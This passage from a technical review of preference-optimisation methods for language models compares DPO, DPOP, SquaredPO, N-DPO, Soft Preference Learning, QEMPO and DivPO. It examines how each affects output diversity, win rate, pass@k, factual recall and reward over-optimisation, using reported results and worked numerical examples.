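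Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback, with and without the bonus, and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations on subjects such as writing, mathematics and role play. GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The diversity scores come from ten answers to each question in four of the benchmark's subject areas.

| Model | MT-Bench: RLHF | MT-Bench: with bonus | EAD: RLHF | EAD: with bonus | Embedding distance: RLHF | Embedding distance: with bonus |
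|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.35 | 5.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.75 | 5.96 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.71 | 4.18 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.98 | 6.08 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The exploration bonus raised the MT-Bench score and both kinds of diversity for all four models. This is better evidence for a benefit than a correlation across training runs would be, because the bonus was the only planned difference between the paired models. The improvements are small, though, especially for Llama-3.2-3B, and only two models improved in the second turn.

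Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the two versions directly. They report that the models with the bonus won between 22% and 33% of these comparisons, but not how many of the rest were ties, so it is unclear which version won more often.

The bonus changes which answers a model tries during training, and so what it can learn from the reward model. That exploration could produce both better answers and more varied ones, so the results don't establish that the variety itself helped. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, how the model explored affected quality even though the final variety was similar. Gemma-2B's Reddit summaries were about as varied when it received the bonus at every token as when it received it at about 20% of tokens, but their average reward was 0.88 instead of 0.95.

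Changing the sampling temperature isolates the effect of variety better, because the model's parameters stay the same. Janiak and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1, which made answers considerably more varied for all six methods. The judge's scores showed no decline in factual accuracy, although the answers became less concise. Generalisation did not consistently improve. On AlpacaEval, the gap in factual accuracy shrank for four methods, including DPO, and grew for PPO and KTO.

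### One answer or many

Nearly all these tests score one answer at a time, which gives variety little chance to help. Its value is clearer when someone can draw many answers and keep the best. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both average 50% on a single attempt. With 16 independent attempts at each problem, the first model still solves only one of them, but the second has a 99.998% chance of solving any given problem at least once.

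Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Karouzos and colleagues found that, among the Olmo 3 models, the base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and the final Think model solved 93%. With 16 attempts, every model solved 94% to 97%. Post-training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

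A user can benefit from pass@16 only if they can recognise a correct answer. Majority voting removes this requirement by choosing the most common answer, but the vote can only be right if at least one answer is right, so its accuracy cannot exceed pass@16. On GSM8K, majority voting could add at most about 4 percentage points for Think, compared with about 40 for the base model.

Voting can use more of that room when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over many values, the correct answer usually wins the vote. If it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, voting makes its results worse.

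The ranking of two models can reverse when more answers are sampled per problem. Li and colleagues tested Tülu models on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. After 2,400 training steps, the model did better at pass@16 than the DPO model it had started from, but worse at pass@256.

For example, suppose one model always solves half the problems and has a 1% chance per attempt on each of the others. It solves about 57% of problems within 16 attempts and 96% within 256. A second model that always solves 70% of problems and never solves the rest is ahead at 16 attempts and far behind at 256. So whether reinforcement learning improved the model depends on how many samples someone draws and checks. As with RankMe, Li and colleagues observed this change but did not manipulate variety separately.

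### The cost in factual recall

Shi and colleagues also tested their models on questions with short factual answers: 3,610 from NaturalQuestionsOpen, which can be answered from Wikipedia, and 7,993 from TriviaQA. On both sets, models that assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred completions in UltraFeedback tended to score better. Shi and colleagues interpret this as better memorisation of facts, at the expense of diversity.

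Their scoring method exaggerates the difference because it penalises long answers. They used the word-level F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's. Asked where Dakar is on the world map, a model with a high likelihood answered "Senegal" and scored 100%. A model with a middling likelihood wrote two correct sentences that named Senegal and described the city's position on the Atlantic coast. Only one of its 22 words (ignoring articles) matched the reference, so it scored 2/23, or 8.7%.

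To check for this problem, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the 7B models' answers to NaturalQuestionsOpen. The scores were higher overall, but the trend was similar. Style is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and some of the models with lower likelihoods probably did recall fewer facts.

The lower recall seems to come from how training changed the model's parameters. Randomness in sampling can't explain it, because the models always chose the most likely next token in this test. Janiak and colleagues likewise found that more random sampling didn't make answers less accurate. Training that moved a model far from its starting point may have removed some facts and also changed the model's wording, in which case the lower recall and the higher n-gram score would be separate effects of the same drift.

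Factual questions also test generalisation, since UltraFeedback isn't a trivia dataset. In the early phase, lower completion likelihood went with better answers to open-ended prompts but worse answers to factual questions. A developer choosing between such models would need to know which kind of question users will ask.

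## When more variety lowers win rate

Shi and colleagues' learning curves show win probability falling late in some runs. The researchers attribute the fall to excessive variety, but its cause is harder to establish.

### Where the best checkpoints lay

All three losses reward a wider gap between the log-likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred completions, but the models with the widest gaps did not have the highest win rates. In the 7B models trained on UltraFeedback, win rates fell in DPO and IPO runs with very wide gaps after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through their single pass over the data. The 35B model showed a similar pattern on BinarizedPref.

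Shi and colleagues also drew heatmaps of win probability, plotting a checkpoint from every 50 steps by the likelihood it gave to preferred and dispreferred completions. The checkpoint with the highest win probability often lay in the middle of the plot. If training should simply make preferred completions more likely and dispreferred ones less likely, that checkpoint would lie at the edge, where no other checkpoint does better on both counts.

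The position of a single best checkpoint is weak evidence. Each loss has more than 200 candidates, from six runs with about 39 checkpoints each, and when scores are noisy, the highest score tends to occur where checkpoints are most numerous. Average win probabilities for each region of the plot would be more reliable.

### What the quadratic fit can show

Shi and colleagues also plotted win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo as a function of the likelihood of the preferred completions, with one point for every 500 steps of each run. A quadratic curve fit the points better than a straight line, with a root-mean-square error 24.42% lower for the 7B model and 25.78% lower for the 35B model. They describe this as clear scaling-law behaviour and report similar results against the other four chatbots.

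A quadratic always fits the same points at least as well as a line, because a line is a quadratic whose squared term is zero. But chance alone is unlikely to explain an improvement this large. Shi and colleagues also plotted answer length, and their p-values for it imply about 97 points for the 7B model and 49 for the 35B model. With that many independent points, a useless extra coefficient would lower the error by only about 0.5% or 1% on average. The points aren't independent, because several come from the same run, but the relationship is probably still curved.

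A relationship can be curved without having a peak. For example, if five evenly spaced models score 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, a quadratic has 78% less error than a line, and the fitted curve peaks before the last point even though the scores never fall. The learning curves are therefore better evidence of a decline than the quadratic fit.

The fit also uses likelihood, not diversity, as its horizontal axis, so a developer can't use it to work out how many distinct n-grams are too many. Average likelihood is an imprecise measure even of how far a model has changed, because a few outlier tokens can account for much of its fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO and found that most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the largest single-token drop in each response was typically about 10.

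### Entropy that rises and then falls

Shi and colleagues looked for signs in the token probabilities that a run had been optimised too far. One sign was that top-10 entropy under DPO and IPO stopped rising and began to fall, which they attribute to irrelevant words becoming more likely. This often happened around when win probability began to fall. In the 35B model, for example, entropy dropped clearly after 500 steps in one DPO run and one IPO run, and win probability fell too.

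The squeezing effect can first raise diversity and then lower it. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training repeatedly lowers the first token's probability. With the update rule that Ren and Sutherland analysed and a step size of 1, entropy rises from 1.20 bits to 1.39 and 1.53 in the first two steps, then falls to 1.44 and 1.02 in the next two. Training first spreads probability over the alternatives, but by the fourth step the second token has 78% of it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that squeezing gets stronger when the dispreferred completion is already unlikely, which would explain why the reversal comes late in training.

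In this example, the second token takes over because it was the next most likely, and it could be a good word. Falling entropy means that a model has become more certain, but its new choices aren't necessarily bad. Falling entropy also complicates the idea that excess variety lowers win probability, because when the models started to do worse, they were becoming less varied at each token and only their wording across prompts was still becoming more varied.

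### Shrinking probability mass under the hinge loss

In the hinge runs, top-10 entropy kept rising, which would be a healthy sign under DPO or IPO, but the total probability of the ten likeliest tokens shrank. This shifts probability to the rest of the vocabulary and makes the output more random. Shi and colleagues warn that a model in this state may mix languages, such as by putting a French word in an English answer. They base this warning on earlier research and did not measure how often their own models mix languages.

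Their low temperature and top-p cutoff should have blocked most such words. A loss of probability mass would do more harm in a product that samples at a higher temperature or without top-p.

The evidence for this second sign is also narrow, because it comes mainly from the 7B hinge runs on UltraFeedback. Shi and colleagues saw no drop in top-10 mass on BinarizedPref at either model size, although those experiments also included the hinge loss. They suggest that the hinge loss behaves differently because it regularises the model differently. The difference may also arise because they averaged log-probabilities per token for the hinge loss but summed them for DPO and IPO.

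### Holding likelihood up with an NLL term

Preventing a large fall in likelihood should help if such a fall is harmful, but in Shi and colleagues' runs, the NLL term affected win probability only where it changed the likelihood of the preferred completions.

In the 35B model, runs with similar likelihoods had similar win probabilities throughout training, regardless of their settings. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the term as a way to regulate likelihood, not as a remedy in itself, because too high a likelihood can also reduce win probability.

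Later results show how much the NLL (SFT) term can lower win rate. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* trained three models on UltraFeedback with plain DPO and with DPO plus this term. The table gives their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, in percentage points.

| Model | Win rate: start | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: DPO + SFT | Tests: DPO | Tests: DPO + SFT |
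|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% | −2.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 4.1% | −3.3 | +0.5 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.7% | −1.6 | −4.9 |

The extra term lowered the win rate of all three models, and two of them ended up worse than before training. In Mistral and Llama, it also reversed the drop in knowledge test scores that DPO had caused. Similarly, higher likelihood went with better factual recall in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Data quality may explain the Llama model's collapse, since UltraFeedback's answers come from a mixture of older models, and imitating them could make a newer model worse.

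Other developers rely on the term. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which describes a family of large language models, calls it crucial for performance at a weight of 0.2. Pang and colleagues also used the term when they obtained their large gain in mathematics. Imitating the preferred completion is probably safer when it contains a correct solution than when it is only the better of two chat answers.

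### Reward over-optimisation

Researchers had previously seen quality rise and then fall in models trained against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

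The proxy's score kept rising, but the true score peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score R followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO. The best-of-n curve is a quadratic that peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the model is no better than it was at the start.

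Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and then checked its predictions for n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10. Shi and colleagues' quadratic in likelihood has not been tested on new data in this way.

Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model to exploit, but they show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model grew. The smallest model declined soonest, and IPO was the least affected of the three losses. Most of the runs with the largest divergence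 had their highest win rate after a quarter of the data.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rate against the fall in the preferred summaries' likelihood, and again found that win rate rose and then declined. They concluded that some fall in likelihood is necessary for improvement. Their result is the closest precedent for Shi and colleagues' curve, and they obtained it with public models and data.

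These results also weaken the case that excess variety causes the decline. Neither study measured variety, and in both, quality rose and then fell with distance from the starting model. Distinct n-grams may keep increasing as that distance grows, while something else makes the model's answers worse.

### Why quality declines without a reward model

More variety may lower win rate because probability moves to answers that no rater has judged. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, in which one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The data contain no information about whether the third is any good. If the reference model assigns the first two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the trained model gives each of them half the time, or gives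 each 0.1% of the time and the third answer 99.8% of the time.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that over-optimisation in DPO is a different problem from over-optimisation in RLHF, because DPO overfits its training pairs while RLHF exploits a reward model's errors. But overfitting from repeated exposure can't explain runs that get worse after a quarter of the data, because no pair has repeated by then.

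In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) see a common cause: both methods treat an estimate of people's preferences, learned from limited data, as if it were exact. Some answers look good under that estimate only because the data contain little information about them, and training favours these along with the answers that really are good.

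Selecting by an imperfect estimate does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. Depending on the errors, quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Gao and colleagues note that if the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Quality declines only if the errors get worse in the direction training pushes the model.

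### How far a model can safely move

Recent theory clarifies why a fall in likelihood can accompany improvement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the optimum of the RLHF objective gains exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The second divergence is the average fall in the log-probability of the reference model's own text, so at the optimum a model can't gain reward without making that text less likely. If the reward is only a proxy for quality, this gain is only in the proxy. The same work shows that true quality can fall further short of the ideal as the proxy's errors grow and as β shrinks.

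The safe distance also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data extends the useful range of K by only about 2.3. By this rule, 100,000 comparisons would justify a divergence only about 0.5 larger than UltraFeedback's 62,600.

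To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, while M itself explained 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained almost as much, 99.0%. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model without training it, so it is uncertain whether the rule holds for DPO.

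The two theories can both be right about the square root, although they seem to disagree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* rejects it as a general law for the optimal gain, while Aouad and colleagues derive it by assuming that true rewards follow a normal distribution. The exact formula reduces to σ√(2K) if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed, but generally does not for other distributions.

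### Could the warning signs stop a run in time?

Developers need another signal for when to stop training, because the training statistics they already have are poor guides. Rafailov and colleagues found that, after controlling for model size, win rate had little or no relationship with either the loss or the share of pairs a model ranks correctly. Zhang and Ranganath show that one model can have a better DPO loss than another but a lower win rate. Barla and colleagues consider validation loss an unreliable basis for early stopping because it is only loosely related to output quality.

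Shi and colleagues propose monitoring entropy and probability mass during training and stopping once entropy falls below a threshold, but they did not test this. They found the two signs by examining finished runs, and their checks on other datasets and model sizes also compared curves after training. They did not set a threshold or count how many false alarms these signs would have given.

The proposed rule also stops training when entropy falls below a threshold, although the observed pattern was a change in entropy's direction. If entropy rises from 1.0 to 1.6 bits and then falls to 1.2, a threshold of 1.0 would never stop the run. A rule that detects the peak would stop it, but random fluctuations also create small peaks, so the developer would have to wait for several lower readings and then go back to an earlier checkpoint. Even a real fall may be temporary. In the 7B runs on BinarizedPref,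 win probability improved when entropy started to rise again, so stopping at the first fall could have ended training too soon.

No later work appears to have used either sign to stop training. The closest, *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), tracks how probability moves among the most likely tokens during reinforcement learning, and argues that averages over the whole vocabulary miss important shifts among these tokens. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) chooses checkpoints to preserve diversity, but it uses the average and spread of rewards for PPO, and rewards, margins and accuracy on new pairs for DPO. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts DPO during training, using a measure of how sensitive the loss still is to further changes in the margin.

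For some tasks, likelihood may be the better signal. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on simulated customer-service tasks that require software tools. The most informative sign of a good checkpoint was that the preferred completions remained more likely than under the reference model. One configuration that overfitted scored only 0.01 on the banking tasks. The apparent conflict with the finding that some fall in likelihood is necessary probably comes from the difference in tasks. A summary or a property listing has many good versions, but a tool call often has only one correct form, so a fall in its likelihood makes the model less likely to produce a correct call.

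## Training methods that adjust likelihood and variety

If a lower likelihood of preferred completions makes a model's answers more varied, a training method that keeps those completions likely should make the answers less varied. If too much variety lowers win rate, a method that adds variety should eventually lower win rate. Researchers have developed both kinds of method, mostly to fix practical problems, and their results show how far these predictions hold.

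### Penalising a fall in likelihood

Razin and colleagues kept preferred completions likely by filtering out pairs of similar answers. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta-\beta\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

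The DPOP penalty applies only when the preferred completion is less likely than under the reference model. Its weight λ ranged from 5 to 500 in the original work, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). Suppose β is 0.1 and λ is 5, and training lowers the preferred completion's log-probability by 10 and the dispreferred one's by 30. The DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, but the DPOP loss rises to 3.05.

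The penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the DPOP loss can still improve despite displacement if the dispreferred completion becomes unlikely enough. In the example, the dispreferred completion's log-probability would have to fall by more than 60, which is possible because it has no lower bound.

Cho and colleagues propose a stricter loss that limits the gain from lowering the dispreferred completion's probability. As long as this loss keeps falling, the preferred completion retains at least a fixed share of its original probability. In theory, though, with a single training pair, the new loss is lowest when the model always gives the preferred completion, which leaves no variety. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the dispreferred completion has zero probability, regardless of how the model divides the remaining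 probability.

### SquaredPO

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL penalty. Let ρ be a completion's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of ρ log ρ over completions sampled from the reference model, and averaging other functions of ρ gives other penalties.

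They argue that because the DPO loss involves only completions in the dataset, it also fits an objective that penalises changes to the probabilities of those completions alone. The function ρ log ρ, where ρ is a completion's new probability divided by its original one, is lowest at ρ = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some unseen completion has at least as high a reward, the optimum of that objective gives every completion in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability.

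SquaredPO uses the function ½(log ρ)², which is lowest at ρ = 1, where the probability has not changed. The resulting loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SquaredPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log\rho_w}{\rho_w}-\beta\,\frac{\log\rho_l}{\rho_l}\right)\right]$$

Without the divisions by ρ, this would be the DPO loss. Dividing by ρ works like a β that grows as a completion becomes less likely, so if the preferred completion's probability halves, its effective β doubles. The loss can still decrease when both completions become less likely. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the function is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

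Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with SquaredPO, and each version was compared with the model before training. After one pass through the data, the DPO version won 51.8% of comparisons and the SquaredPO version 50.8%. After four passes, DPO had dropped to 34.7%, while SquaredPO was at 51.0%. The likelihood of the preferred summaries also fell much less under SquaredPO. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

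This fits the idea that a large fall in likelihood damages quality. But SquaredPO barely beat the starting model at any point, so it may have avoided the damage by changing the model very little. Pipano and colleagues did not measure output diversity.

### Normalised rewards

To stop probability moving to completions outside the pair, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a penalty to DPO that keeps the pair's total likelihood near its original value:

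$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars mark length-normalised probabilities, each of which is the geometric mean of a completion's token probabilities. This method, N-DPO, also length-normalises the DPO part of the loss.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a rater prefers B to A. DPO might change these to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, although the data contain no information about C. If the total for A and B must stay at 0.7, training can move them to 0.05 and 0.65, leaving C at 0.3. In practice, this constraint protects C less strictly, because average token probabilities don't add up to the share of answers a model gives.

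The same example shows why a method that keeps the preferred answer's likelihood high doesn't necessarily reduce variety. The preferred answer ends with a probability of 0.25 in one case and 0.65 in the other, yet the entropy is almost the same, at 1.08 and 1.14 bits. Both entropies are lower than the original 1.57 bits.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* compares N-DPO with DPO and DPOP on three models trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

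| Model | Start | DPO | DPOP | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |

N-DPO had the highest win rate for every model, and DPOP never improved on the starting model. N-DPO also outscored DPO by 1.8 to 6.3 percentage points on the tests of knowledge and common sense. N-DPO's win rates dropped when the penalty's weight was set to zero, so length normalisation alone doesn't explain why they were better.

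In the Llama model, the preferred completions stayed about as likely as before throughout N-DPO training, while the win rate rose by 6 points. This is evidence against Rafailov and colleagues' conclusion that likelihood must fall somewhat for the model to improve. It also suggests that DPOP's poor results come from its particular way of keeping likelihood up. With λ = 5, DPOP gives the preferred completion six times the weight of the dispreferred one while its penalty is active. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 2, this weighting would make both completions more likely, but the dispreferred one would gain faster, so the model would lose some of the preference it had learned.

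The study does not measure output diversity either. Of the interventions on likelihood, only the NLL experiment by Shi and colleagues also tracked variety. Sampling several answers per prompt from matched DPO and N-DPO models would be a simple way to test the link between likelihood and variety again, since the two models differ so clearly in likelihood.

### Soft Preference Learning

Other methods try to increase variety directly. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), from Slocum and colleagues, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy, which depends on how likely the answers are under the reference model:

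$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\big[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\alpha\log\pi(y)\big]$$

When α equals β, this is the RLHF objective. For other values, the rearrangement that gives the RLHF optimum π* leads to

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{SPL}}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\big(r(y)/\alpha\big)\propto\pi^*(y)^{1/T},\qquad T=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The last step holds because raising $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ to the power β/α gives the middle expression. T therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers. RLHF raises raters' shares to the power 1/β, while this method raises them to the power 1/α. If 55% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives that answer 88% of the time at T = 1, 73% at T = 2, and 55% at T = 10.

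Like DPO, SPL can train on preference pairs without a reward model:

$$L_{\mathrm{SPL}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

### Two kinds of temperature

Ordinary temperature sampling raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1 before each draw. Long texts deteriorate quickly when t rises above about 1. For example, suppose that at each step one suitable token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the rest equally. At t = 1, 90% of 100-token answers contain no unsuitable token. That share falls to 23% at t = 1.2 and to almost nothing at t = 1.5.

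Sequence-level temperature rescales the probabilities of all complete answers together, so it never changes which answer is most likely, whereas token-level temperature rescales at each token and can change it. Suppose an answer has two possible openings, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The first leads to one main continuation with probability 0.7 and to 30 rare ones with probability 0.01 each. The second leads to one continuation with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2. The most likely answer uses the first opening and has probability 0.385, and the next most likely uses the second and has probability 0.36. At a temperature of 2, token-level scaling changes these probabilities to 0.11 and 0.32, reversing their order, while sequence-level scaling changes them to 0.17 and 0.16.

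Keeping the order doesn't guarantee good samples. The combined probability of the 30 rare continuations rises from 17% to 41% under token-level scaling and to 59% under sequence-level scaling, so if they were nonsense, the sequence-level method would produce more of it. In the example with 10,000 unsuitable tokens, where each draw is independent, the two methods give identical results. The formula alone can't explain why SPL's text stays readable. The training data may explain it, because the SPL loss compares only completions in the dataset, which are mostly fluent, and never directly rewards nonsense.

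### What SPL did to variety and quality

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and values of T from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity by embedding distance and by GPT-4o mini's ratings of logical disagreement and variety of content. They measured quality by win rate on a benchmark of mostly technical requests, the score from a reward model, and the likelihood of the answers under the reference model.

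These measures gave nine pairings of diversity with quality, and SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine. In six, it also beat every sampling method tested, including min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. More variety eventually lowered quality under SPL too, but its answers never became mostly nonsense, even at the highest values of T.

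The judge rated the content of DPO's garbled high-temperature answers as less varied, so part of SPL's advantage on that measure reflects readability.

To test repeated sampling, Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and drew 128 answers to each mathematics problem. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once.

| Method | GSM8K, medium | GSM8K, hard | MATH, medium | MATH, hard |
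|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, t = 1 | 85.3% | 48.8% | 69.1% | 28.0% |
| DPO, t = 1.1 | 80.2% | 54.1% | 62.7% | 30.6% |
| DPO, t = 1.2 | 63.9% | 21.7% | 46.9% | 21.3% |
| SPL, T = 1.1 | 81.1% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 29.2% |
| SPL, T = 1.2 | 74.4% | 43.1% | 67.0% | 31.9% |

Variety helped on hard problems but hurt on medium ones. It also hurt when the model had only one attempt. On easy GSM8K problems, DPO solved 34% in one attempt, while SPL at T = 1.1 solved 24%. Allowing more attempts can hide such losses on easy problems and magnify small gains on hard ones. If the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of solving it within 128 attempts rises from 12% to 47%.

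The best SPL setting differed between the two datasets, and on hard GSM8K problems SPL with T = 1.2 did worse than plain DPO. Only 200 problems came from each dataset, across all difficulty levels, so gaps of a point or two mean very little. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems, so a change in sampling can sometimes match the benefit of retraining.

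### Entropy under a quality constraint

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, maximise entropy while requiring the average reward to be at least as high as RLHF's. The solution of this method, QEMPO, has no reference model in it:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{QEMPO}}(y)\propto\exp\!\big(\lambda r(y)\big)$$

A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence from the reference model. Its loss for preference pairs is the SPL loss in different notation. At the study's main settings, QEMPO-KL corresponds to SPL with β = 0.01 and α = 0.014, or T = 1.4.

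Pan and colleagues test SPL as a separate baseline and call it unstable. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SPL scored 6.71 out of 10 on MT-Bench and QEMPO-KL scored 7.31. They attribute the instability to SPL treating entropy and cross-entropy separately, but QEMPO-KL does the same, so the difference in scores must come from the chosen weights or other details of training.

QEMPO without the KL limit had the more consistent results. Pan and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and averaged measures of lexical, semantic and syntactic diversity. For all four models, QEMPO produced more diverse outputs than the RLHF baseline and scored higher on MT-Bench, though the MT-Bench gains for the two larger models were only 0.02 and 0.04. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 42.9 for diversity and 6.54 on MT-Bench with QEMPO, compared with 40.4 and 6.30 with the baseline.

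The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. The researchers set 1/λ to 0.004 by hand, so training on pairs never checks whether the quality constraint is met. At that value, if raters split 51/49 between two completions, the optimal policy splits probability between them 99.995% to 0.005%. RLHF at β = 0.01 with equal reference probabilities would split it 98% to 2%. QEMPO's target is therefore less varied than RLHF's for such a pair, so its measured diversity probably depends on what a short training run does before reaching the optimum.

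In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues added an entropy term to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. When the term applied to all answers, entropy rose too far and reward dropped sharply, because the model could improve its objective by becoming more random even when its answers were wrong. Applying the term only to correct answers stabilised training. The resulting models solved about as many problems as RLHF-trained models in one attempt and more when given many attempts, especially on harder datasets.

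### Choosing rare but good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how training pairs are selected. The model generates many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Answers in the top ρ% of the range of scores are candidates for the preferred completion, and those in the bottom ρ% are candidates for the dispreferred one. DivPO picks the most unusual candidate from the top group and the least unusual from the bottom group. One measure of diversity counts an answer as more unusual the lower its probability under the model.

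When the preferred completions are good answers that the model rarely gives, making them more likely should increase variety. Raising likelihood is otherwise expected to reduce variety, so its effect depends on which completions the dataset prefers.

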